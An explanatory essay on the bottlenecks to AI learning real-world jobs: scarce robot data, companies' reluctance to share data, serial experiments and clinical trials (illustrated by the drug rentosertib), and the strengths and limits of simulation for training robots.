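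No large public archive of robot movements exists, so developers have had to create one. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a common method, remote operation, in which a person uses controls to move a robot through a task, such as pouring water into a glass, while a computer records the robot's state and the view from its cameras. A model learns to predict the robot's next movement from these records. Because the records come from the robot itself, they match what it can physically do. But every hour of data requires both a robot and an operator. The operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the data is useful.

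The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train large language and image models. The largest reported dataset from remotely operated robots contained about one year of robot activity, and many teams of people and robots took almost a year to collect it. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as those models were trained on would take 100,000 years. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg thought it too difficult to extract precise three-dimensional movements from it.

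The estimate assumes that collection never speeds up and that robots need as much data as language models do. Collection has since become much faster, mainly because companies now record people instead of robots. The startup Generalist uses devices worn by people to gather the training data described in its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Xiaomi (2026) uses handheld grippers, which produce movements that a robot's gripper can copy. Others, including the simulation company Lightwheel, rely on first-person video. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) presents Lightwheel's dataset. Nvidia adds continuous tracking of the head and hands, as *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) explains.

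| Dataset | Date | Hours | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg | August 2025 | About 8,800 | Remotely operated robots |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | Mostly wearable devices on people |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices on people |
| Xiaomi | July 2026 | 100,000, plus 7,200 from robots | Handheld grippers, then robots in homes |
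| Lightwheel, in Paxton | September 2026 | 100,000 | First-person video |
| Memories.ai, in Shao | November 2026 | Over 1 million | First-person video |
| Nvidia, in O’Shei | November 2026 | 1 million, of which 100,000 public | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

Goldberg's 100,000 years equal about 880 million hours if every day counts as 24 hours. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and at that rate it would have needed almost 1,700 years to collect that many. Memories.ai reports collecting a million hours a month, a rate that would take 73 years. Memories.ai aims to have more than 10 million hours by March 2027.

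However, a robot learns less from an hour of human video than from an hour of its own experience. Video does not record joint forces or touch, and developers must translate a hand's movements into those of a particular gripper. Rick Zhuang of Nvidia told Shao that reliable labels are especially hard to produce when objects hide part of the hand or when one action blends into the next. Zhuang considers human video most useful when combined with robot demonstrations and simulation.

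The second assumption, that robots need as much data as language models, also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model only on recordings of people, then gave it about an hour of robot data for each new task. It succeeded 99% of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. The earlier GEN-0 averaged 64%, and models trained without the human recordings averaged 19%. If an hour were always enough, 10,000 tasks would require only slightly more robot data than Goldberg's largest dataset. But Generalist chose fairly simple tasks and acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task tested.

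In November 2025 the company had already declared that robotics was "No Longer Limited By Data". Its own measurements make this hard to accept. GEN-0's prediction error on a given task followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pre-training, and D_c and α are constants that the researchers fit for each task. Under this law, more data always reduces the error, but each halving of the error requires 2^(1/α) times as much data. Generalist also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, so total hours are only a rough guide to progress.

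Roboticists disagree about how far data alone can advance the field. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on the question, which MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises. Russ Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the number of demonstrations across various tasks grew, it began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program. Aude Billard replied that physical tasks vary without limit and that real-world data is scarce, while Leslie Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Adding explicit models of physics might reduce the data robots need, especially where a rare failure would be dangerous.

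In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a response to the debate, the roboticist Chris Paxton credits recent progress to cheap equipment. A mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. Paxton expects data to solve robotics eventually, but thinks human demonstrations will run out and robots will have to improve through their own practice.

Goldberg also wants robots to gather their own data, but by doing paid work. Engineers would combine learned skills with conventional methods based on geometry and physics, so that robots become reliable enough to sell before they are general. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has followed this plan with machines that sort packages. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of robot data. That is far more than the largest dataset from remote operation,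 but it covers a narrow job. The company has since used the data to teach robots the related skill of stacking packages.

### Why companies refuse to share their data

Davidson is more confident that people could record data quickly than that companies would share it. A company's proprietary data often sets it apart from its competitors. If an AI developer trains a general model on that data, competitors can buy the same expertise. For this reason, the most successful sales pitch to businesses is currently a promise never to train on their data.

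Davidson first answers that developers could pay companies a very high price for their data. An AI trained on a company's data could create far more value across the economy than the company itself could earn from that data. The developer could therefore offer more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares, and still gain. But some chief executives would rather keep running their business, and others may overvalue their data or hold out for a higher price.

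Davidson illustrates the bargaining problem with three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company gets $4 of that because it controls the scarce ingredient. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before. A sale by all three is also unstable, because however they divide the $9, at least one company receives $3 or less and would earn $4 by refusing to sell.

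Davidson is unsure how realistic this example is. A developer could make an offer that takes effect only if all three companies accept, so nobody profits from refusing after the others have sold. Each company could still delay the deal to demand a larger share. But in an industry with hundreds of similar companies, a developer could probably do without any one of them. It can also hire former employees, as OpenAI did with people who had worked at JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They bring much of the skill, though they cannot bring confidential files.

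Davidson finds a second answer more convincing. A developer could fine-tune a model (train it further) on one company's data and let only that company use the result. The company would keep its advantage and gain a capable AI. Learning would be slower, though, because the developer could not pool data from many companies.

Such an arrangement still requires the company to trust the developer. Companies can avoid this by training openly available models themselves. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that a growing number of companies want to own their AI and can adapt an open model with a fraction of a leading developer's resources. Mercor sells the data and testing for this, and in November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. If many companies train their own models, AI may learn their work without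 any single system learning all of it.

Employees may also resist training their replacements. Critics of Meta's recording programme call it workplace surveillance under another name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers*. Privacy law could restrict the use of customers' data, although Davidson doubts it would be a strong barrier. Companies already give sensitive data to cloud providers under standard contracts, fine-tuning can happen on their own systems, and AI should become good at removing protected details. But Davidson expects real delays in heavily regulated industries.

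Companies that refuse to share data will find it hard to hold out once a rival has cut its costs with AI. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. This is less plausible for hospitals, courts and government departments, which face little competition and hold some of the most sensitive records. But AI may not need every employer's cooperation to learn a job. A few willing hospitals could supply enough data to teach it much of hospital administration, and refusals by other hospitals would mainly delay its use.

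## Experiments and studies that cannot be hurried

An AI can learn from recordings how people do a job, but some skills may also require practice, in which each attempt builds on the result of the last. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost everything important this way. Someone in a complex occupation has spent 20 to 30 years acting, getting feedback and trying again. A faster computer would do little to speed up an AI that learned this way. If it refined its technique after every soufflé, it would take as long as a human cook to bake a hundred.

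Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose that algorithms and chips good enough for AGI arrive shortly before 2043. If AIs then needed 30 years of practice, the first AI chemists and lawyers would appear only around 2073. They estimate a 40% chance that somebody finds a much faster way of training in time for 2043. They multiply this by nine other probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, defined as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Raising the 40% to 100% would increase the result only to 1%, so most of their pessimism comes from the other steps, especially the cost of computing power.

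### Dependent steps

The soufflé example follows a simple rule:

minimum time = D × τ

If each of D steps needs the result of the step before, and each step takes time τ, the whole series takes at least D × τ. For example, if a soufflé takes 40 minutes, a hundred attempts that each depend on the last take about 67 hours. Running more copies of the AI does not reduce this minimum. When steps differ in length, the minimum is the total duration of the longest chain of dependent steps.

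Copies help when the attempts do not depend on one another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of a grid search, in which a cook tries every combination on a list of ingredient ratios. The cook can write the whole list in advance, so a hundred copies of the cook with a hundred ovens could finish in 40 minutes.

Many problems fall between these extremes, and for these, extra copies can reduce D itself. Suppose an oven has 1,000 temperature settings and each soufflé shows only whether the oven was too hot or too cool. A cook with one oven can start in the middle and halve the range with each soufflé. With nine ovens, the cook can divide the range into ten parts at once.

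| Ovens | Rounds (D) | Soufflés baked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 2 hours |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 40 minutes |

Finishing a soufflé experiment ten times sooner takes about a hundred times as many soufflés. That increase is feasible in a kitchen but not in a trial with patients. Some steps also have to happen in order, however much money is spent. For example, a new shop assistant has to hear the manager explain how to restock the shelves before asking a follow-up question.

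### How an AI could learn sooner than a person

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that an AI only has to learn each skill once, because developers can copy the result. They imagine giving one AI a school education, sending copies to study different subjects, and later placing hundreds of copies of one trained medicinal chemist in a drug company. The serial training time would then apply once per occupation instead of once per worker, and AIs could train for different occupations simultaneously, but copying would not shorten the first chemist's training.

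The first chemist could still save time by working nonstop. Five years of full-time employment is about 10,000 hours, which fits into 14 months of continuous practice. This only works if laboratories, customers or colleagues are available around the clock.

An AI can also skip much of the education. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared training without practice to raising a child strapped to a chair, with only films, sounds and other sensations to learn from. They thought pre-training on huge records of human activity was unlikely to produce the equivalent of a college graduate quickly enough for so many different tasks. Language models have since learned much of what schools and universities teach by predicting text, and some can now solve famous open problems in mathematics. The estimate of 20 to 30 years is therefore far too long for work that depends mainly on written knowledge. It remains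 more plausible for skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down.

Many copies of an AI system can practice at the same time, and developers can use all their results to update one shared model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that this wastes some experience, since a hundred copies may bake a hundred soufflés from the same bad recipe before anyone corrects it. The waste matters little when attempts take little time and money. They note that DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second, which was possible only because a computer can run many fast games at once. A company cannot test products on the market at anything close to that rate.

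Better experiments can also reduce the number of steps. A cook who puts a thermometer in the soufflé learns more from each attempt than one who only sees whether it collapses. An AI that chose its measurements well might need ten attempts where a person needs a hundred, but each attempt would still take 40 minutes.

### One medicine's path from computer to patients

Studies of the human body offer fewer such shortcuts. Rentosertib, a drug that the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine designed with AI, shows which parts of drug development AI has shortened so far. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

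Insilico's software analysed data from diseased tissue, scientific papers and other records, then ranked proteins by their promise as drug targets. For idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, it ranked a little-studied protein called TNIK first. A second program generated molecules that could block TNIK, and chemists made and tested a selection of them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development. *AI Meets IPF*, published by Springer Nature Communities, reports that the first tests in people came 30 months after the project began.

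Clinical trials usually have three phases. Phase I checks safety, often in healthy volunteers. One such trial of rentosertib had 78 participants. Phase II looks for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients, and Phase III tests whether the benefit holds in a larger group. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the date of the original discovery and the company's plans up to 2030.

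| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| 2021 | Insilico chooses a molecule |
| 2022 | Tests in people begin |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the Phase IIa results |
| September 2026 | The first Phase III patient receives a dose |
| November 2028 | The last patient joins the trial (planned) |
| December 2029 | First results (planned) |
| March 2030 | Application for approval (planned) |
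| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) |

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase IIa trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. Each dosing schedule had 18 patients (AJMC, *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*). The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo.

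The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out after a full breath. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres with the placebo. A review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but a few unusual patients can shift the average of a group of 18, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

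The Phase III trial addresses both weaknesses. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan for 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres to take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose. The design resembles that of the trial that led to US approval of a conventionally discovered drug, nerandomilast, in October 2025. That trial also lasted 52 weeks, with 1,177 patients in 36 countries (AJMC, 2025), so designing a drug with AI has not made the final test any shorter.

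AI shortened the search for a molecule to 18 months. Insilico says this stage usually takes the industry two and a half to four years, which implies a saving of 12 to 30 months. After the search, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If approval comes in September 2030, the whole path will have taken nearly 11 years, 9–19% less than with a conventional search. These savings are rough estimates because they rely on an industry average supplied by a company that sells the software.

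The body's own pace explains only part of the remaining wait. The planned Phase III programme runs for 48 months from first dose to approval:

- 26 months to enrol patients
- 12 months to treat the last patient
- 1 month to obtain first results
- 3 months to prepare the application
- 6 months for regulators to decide

Enrolment takes longest, but adding centres could speed it up because they can recruit in parallel. At the planned rate, each centre recruits about one patient every four months. If five times as many centres recruited at that rate, they could finish in about five months. Reviewers using AI might also get through the paperwork in weeks. Together, these changes would cut the total from 48 months to roughly 20, including 12 months of treatment. Only a different measure of success could shorten the treatment period, and a larger trial would not reveal a side effect that first appears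 after ten months any sooner.

AI could also save time by preventing failures, since a company that spends years testing a drug that doesn't work has to start again with another. Insilico uses AI to predict trial results as well as to design molecules, but it will take many more trials to show whether this works. In 2025, Springer Nature Communities stated that no drug discovered with AI had yet completed clinical testing.

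### The limit on speeding up a project

A general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up part of a project:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time that people spend on thinking, and s is how many times faster AI does the thinking. If the project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes f/s, and everything else still takes 1 − f. The speed-up is the old total divided by the new one. However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

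| Share spent on thinking (f) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A ten-year project that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments would take a little over five years with AI that thinks 100 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save only another few weeks. For the drug rentosertib, a conventional search would have taken four years, or 30% of the total time. Insilico did the search 2.7 times faster, which would make the whole process 1.23 times faster. Even an instant search would have made it only about 1.4 times faster.

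Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to whole economies in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because people who want a house will not accept more essays instead. The table gives the same figure for f = 50% and s = 100. Similarly, if a scientist's job is to summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes, the speed of pipetting still limits the research after the summaries are automated.

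Ramani and Wang use this to argue against explosive growth. Income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown at a trend rate above 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They list housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up more than a third of the US economy, as sectors where regulation and complicated physical processes hold back growth.

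Their argument is strongest while AI can do only some of the necessary tasks. Pipetting is a bottleneck only until a robot can do it, and AGI combined with good robots would remove most bottlenecks that consist of human labour. They would not remove the wait for a cell to divide or for concrete to set, because that wait involves no labour to automate. The formula also treats the project's steps as fixed, although a clever researcher may find a way to avoid the slow one.

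### What greater intelligence can and cannot speed up

Amodei weighs both possibilities in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei asks what would limit such a system and names five things:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells, animals and machinery take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
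- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions restrict what anyone may do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI could find ways around many of them, for example by developing tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals.

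Amodei predicts that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that better scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took 25 years to see how to use it because they lacked the idea rather than an experiment. Many such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could work on them in parallel.

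Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration. The difference is that more copies of an AI can pursue more discoveries at once, but a long chain of animal experiments can't fit into a single year unless nearly all of them succeed the first time.

Under the formula, Amodei's main prediction that biology will move ten times faster requires waiting and physical work to take no more than a tenth of the time that waiting, physical work and thinking take together today. Rentosertib is far from meeting this condition, because clinical development alone will have taken most of its 11 years. The prediction therefore depends on AI shortening trials as well when it is applied to medicines.

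Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. In a standard comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei believes two months would have been enough. On this view, a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish.

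This is plausible for an infection that people catch and recover from within weeks, but much harder for diseases that develop slowly. If rentosertib were twice as effective as expected, Insilico could enrol far fewer patients, but each would still need to take it long enough to show that the benefit lasts. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing research, where outcomes take decades, and suggests looking for reliable biological markers that show early whether a treatment works. Researchers first have to check that such a marker predicts later health, which takes a long study unless they can use samples and records from the past.

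In an online discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader said that human-like robots could make real-world experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. Automated laboratories already offer a limited test of this idea. Insilico and its collaborators used one to study ageing cells and found that blocking TNIK reduced several signs of ageing. The result suggests new uses for rentosertib, a drug that blocks TNIK, but it comes from cells in a dish, and Insilico says it does not establish the drug as an anti-ageing therapy. Proffitt observes that the company's Phase III trial is "surprisingly traditional" despite its robotic laboratories.

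How much a laboratory gains from automation depends on why its experiments are slow. Suppose a biologist spends one day preparing cells, waits seven days for them to grow and spends two days analysing the results. If robots and AI cut the preparation and analysis to an hour each, the cycle shrinks from ten days to about seven, which is only 1.4 times faster. But the laboratory could run thousands of these experiments side by side, which may reduce the number of rounds it needs. A tenfold gain is more realistic where most of the delay comes from people's working hours rather than the cells.

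Beyond biology, Cotra measures the effect of such delays by how much physical technology would advance in each calendar year once AI does all of the scientists' intellectual work. The unit is a year of progress at the average pace of the last 20 years or so. A country that stayed six months ahead in AI might gain a lead of centuries in weapons on the fastest view that Cotra describes, but hardly any lead if physical research kept its old pace.

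On the fastest view, physical technology might advance by two centuries in six months, a 400-fold speed-up. By the formula, physical steps could then take up at most 0.25% of today's research time, or less than one day a year. AI could meet that limit only by predicting the results of nearly all experiments without running them, or by inventing much faster ways to run them. The experience with rentosertib fits Cotra's slower view better, in which physical delays stretch the change over several years, although today's AI is much weaker than the AI Cotra has in mind.

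### Which delays hold back AGI itself

Missing evidence about slow outcomes does little to delay AGI where human experts lack it too, as with running a company for decades. If each project took 11 years, as rentosertib did, a drug developer could follow at most three from start to finish in a 40-year career. Drug developers must therefore learn mainly from faster feedback, such as laboratory results, and from other people's records of past projects. An AI can learn from the same sources.

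Practice that has to be done one attempt after another could delay AGI more in work that people learn through thousands of quick attempts, such as negotiating or managing a team. If AI had become as efficient a learner as a person, and the slowest jobs took people five to ten years of full-time practice to learn, an AI practising around the clock would need 14 to 28 months. It would need longer if customers and colleagues were available only during office hours, and less time if copies of it pooled their experience. On these assumptions the delay is one to three years, compared with the 30 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared, and the practice could start as soon as AI was able to learn usefully from it. An AI that still learned much less efficiently than people would take longer wherever it could not practise in parallel.

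The AI Futures Project's test for top-expert-dominating AI has a stricter deadline of three months' preparation, which is about 2,200 hours of continuous work, or just over a year of a full-time job. An AI would fail the test for an occupation if mastering it took several years' worth of practice in which each step depended on the one before, unless the AI could make up the difference by pooling experience or choosing its practice better.

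Physical experiments can also hold back AGI by delaying the hardware it runs on. If AGI needs chips much better than today's, engineers will have to develop and manufacture them, and a chip factory cannot test a new process until it has built the equipment. If existing chips are good enough, this delay affects only how cheaply and widely people can use AGI. AI researchers' software experiments take time too, but they depend on computers rather than on cells, patients or factories.

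The effects of AGI face longer delays. A medicine for a slowly progressing disease would probably still take several years to reach patients, even if AI designed it in a day and recruited trial participants immediately. Work done entirely on computers has no such wait, so AGI could transform accounting or programming years before it transformed medicine. The date of transformative AI therefore depends partly on how much of the economy has to change for AI to count as transformative. If automating office work is enough, we can expect it soon after AGI, but if new medicines, factories and power plants are also required, it would take years longer.

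## Whether simulation can replace real-world data

An AI that practises in the real world has to wait for a soufflé to bake or a customer to reply. In a simulation, a computer calculates the result of each action, so the AI can make thousands of attempts at once, often much faster than in real time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would need new simulation techniques, or new ways to practise in parallel, to learn faster than people do.

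Simulation works best when developers know the rules that determine what happens next, each trial costs little, and a computer can score the result. Most real work does not meet all three conditions, so how much simulation can help depends on how closely an imperfect simulator has to match reality.

### Chess as the ideal case

Chess meets all three conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from its rules, without any human games. Its network began with random weights and played against itself. Before each move, the program used the rules to look ahead, running 800 simulations in about 40 milliseconds. When a game ended, the rules also determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the winner more accurately from each position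 and to favour the moves that came out best in the look-ahead. As the network improved, so did the look-ahead, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play AlphaZero's 44 million training games and another 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four of its nine hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish. A person playing one-hour games around the clock would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games.

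A simulated game of chess is also a real game of chess, so the skill AlphaZero learned in simulation carried over fully to real opponents. Few jobs can be simulated this exactly. No rulebook determines how a client will react to a contract, and a robot's simulator only approximates the floor the robot will walk on.

### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

Engineers know the laws of motion, but not the exact friction in every robot joint or how slippery a particular floor will be, so their simulations contain errors. These errors cause the simulation-to-reality gap, which is the drop in performance when a robot learns a skill in simulation and then uses it in the real world.

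DeepMind's work on robot soccer shows the usual way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall to play one against one. They first built a physics model of the robots, the ball and the pitch. To model the motors, they attached a known load to a real motor, drove it back and forth at various speeds, and adjusted the simulated motor's friction, damping and maximum force until it moved the same way.

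Next, they varied the model at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Each simulated episode had its own floor friction, errors in the joint angles, delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds and extra weight of up to half a kilogram somewhere on the torso. They also gave the robot a random push every one to three seconds. A robot that copes with these variations will probably cope with the real world, as long as the real values lie within the simulated ranges. Too much variation makes a robot overcautious, so they varied only a few things.

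The robots then trained through RL. One network learned to get up from the ground and another to score goals. A final network learned to combine the two skills while playing against earlier copies of itself. The computers simulated a total of 912 days of training in 240 hours, about 91 times faster than real time. Real robots could hardly have practised for that long, because their hip joints worked loose and needed regular repairs.

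Lastly, the researchers tested the network on real robots without further training. When a robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts (58%), compared with 35 of 50 (70%) in simulation. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference. The real robots walked almost three times as fast as with a conventional walking program. When the researchers trained the network without the random variations and pushes, the robots fell over every step or two.

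The simulation treated the motors as ideal, but the real robots' behaviour depended so much on battery charge that they could play for only five to ten minutes at a time. The robots also relied on cameras around the pitch to track the players and the ball.

By 2026, similar methods worked on larger robots and for more skills. *AGILE* (2026) reports that five skills, including standing up and dancing, transferred to real humanoids. The main problems during development were inaccurate models of motors and physical contact, and movements too violent for real motors to follow. The researchers had no motion-tracking system, so they judged the real robots by eye. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot trained entirely in simulation walked at least as well as it did with the manufacturer's controller.

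Varying a list of physical properties in simulation protects a robot only against the errors its designers thought to include. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a test on a full-sized humanoid. The robot walked on uneven and slippery laboratory floors with every training method the researchers tried, including ordinary domain randomisation. They then gave it different feet, each 3 kilograms heavier, and sent it over rough ground. Every version trained with ordinary randomisation fell, while all those trained with a new method, which disturbs the forces at the simulated joints directly, stayed upright. These broader disturbances seem to cover some of the errors that designers don't anticipate.

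Handling objects is harder than walking, because success often depends on exactly how a hand touches something. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested humanoids on tasks that combine the two. A pretrained robot model that learned from 100 simulated demonstrations completed 43.3% of its attempts on a real robot, about the same as one that learned from 100 real demonstrations. After training on 800 simulated demonstrations, the model succeeded 69% of the time with starting positions, tables and objects that the real demonstrations had not covered, compared with 23% after training on the 100 real demonstrations. The comparison is uneven because the simulated set was eight times as large, but the main advantage of a simulator is that it can easily produce extra examples.

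### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers have no convenient equations for many objects a robot might handle, such as a crumpled towel. A world model doesn't need such equations because it is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next. In robotics, it typically predicts the next camera image from the current one and a planned movement.

The developers can then train the robot's control network using these predictions. The control network chooses a movement, the world model predicts the result, and this repeats until the attempt ends. Another model classifies the attempt as a success or failure, which provides the reward for RL. Finally, the developers test the control network on the real robot.

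In 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, by Ye and colleagues, presented an early success in video games, a system called EfficientZero. Unlike AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, EfficientZero had to learn from experience how each game responded to its moves. It then used its own predictions to plan ahead. After about two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was 9% above that of human testers. DQN, an earlier system from DeepMind, needed about 500 times as much play to do similarly well.

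Forethought's Tom Davidson cites EfficientZero as one of several promising ways to improve sample efficiency. He counts only the real-world data an AI needs to learn a job, not simulated practice. Atari games are a favourable case, though, because they are small, predictable worlds where the score is always available.

During 2026, several groups found that practice in a world model also helps real robots:

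- *World-Gymnast* (2026) compared a world model with a hand-built simulator. Practice in the world model led to clearly better results on three of four real-robot tasks.
- In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), robots first imitated 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. RL with feedback from a world model then raised their average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.
- *WorldSample* (2026) combined simulated practice with practice on the real robot. Average success on five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for a method that used only real practice, and training took no longer.

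These are large gains, but the tasks were mostly short ones such as stacking cups, and the researchers who invented each method also tested it. Results were weaker when conditions varied more. *WoVR* (2026) reports that one earlier method raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points on a precise robot arm, but by only 3.4 points on a less precise one. In *WoVR+* (2026), extra training on simulated attempts raised the success rate from 71% to 91% when the objects always started in the same arrangement, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% when their starting arrangement varied.

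### The circularity objection

Sceptics argue that a simulator is only as good as the knowledge of reality that goes into it. Transformer describes their objection as a catch-22. Current models do not understand messy real environments well enough to generate realistic data about them, and will not until they have such data.

The objection is right that simulation cannot supply missing facts. If nobody has measured how long a new drug stays in the blood, simulating a patient will not reveal it. But simulation can work out the consequences of known facts, and a few facts can have many consequences. AlphaZero used the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, to rediscover the most common human openings and then surpass every human player. In the soccer project, a physics engine and some measurements of a motor were enough to simulate two and a half years of practice.

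Davidson also suggests that automated researchers could use simulated and other digital tasks to develop their more efficient learning algorithm. They might develop it on programming and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar accounting software or government computer systems, then try it on a few physical tasks. The simulated tasks would need to be varied enough to expose an algorithm that works only in narrow conditions, but they would not have to match any real job closely. Davidson points out that human learning abilities evolved for life on the savanna but also work for advanced mathematics.

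Each job would still need some real data, and sceptics doubt that an algorithm developed in digital settings would work as well in the physical world. However, the same basic network design already handles text, images and robot control.

The objection is strongest for work that depends on how people behave. A language model can play the client in a practice negotiation, but its behaviour comes largely from written accounts of clients. An AI that practised against it could become very good at persuading the simulated client and learn little about real ones. RL environments for office work have the same weakness when a task depends on how a colleague reacts rather than on a file that a computer can check. Davidson acknowledges that models often learn less from AI-generated data than from human data, and that with current methods, a mixture with some human data often works better than purely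 synthetic data.

However, even a poor simulator can be improved if training in it makes a robot just good enough to attempt a task. Recordings of the attempts then provide new data for the simulator. The catch-22 therefore prevents progress only where AI cannot act in the real world at all until it is competent, for example because a mistake could kill someone.

### How errors build up and how real data corrects them

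Even a very accurate simulator becomes unreliable over a long task. If each step has the same independent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has an independent chance p of an error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per step, the chance over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Steps | 1% chance of error per step | 0.1% chance of error per step |
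|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A simulator that makes a tenth as many errors can run for about ten times as many steps before it becomes equally unreliable. Real simulators do not follow this rule exactly. A world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so one error makes others more likely. But some errors are harmless. If the model places a cup a millimetre too far to the left, the robot may still learn to pick it up.

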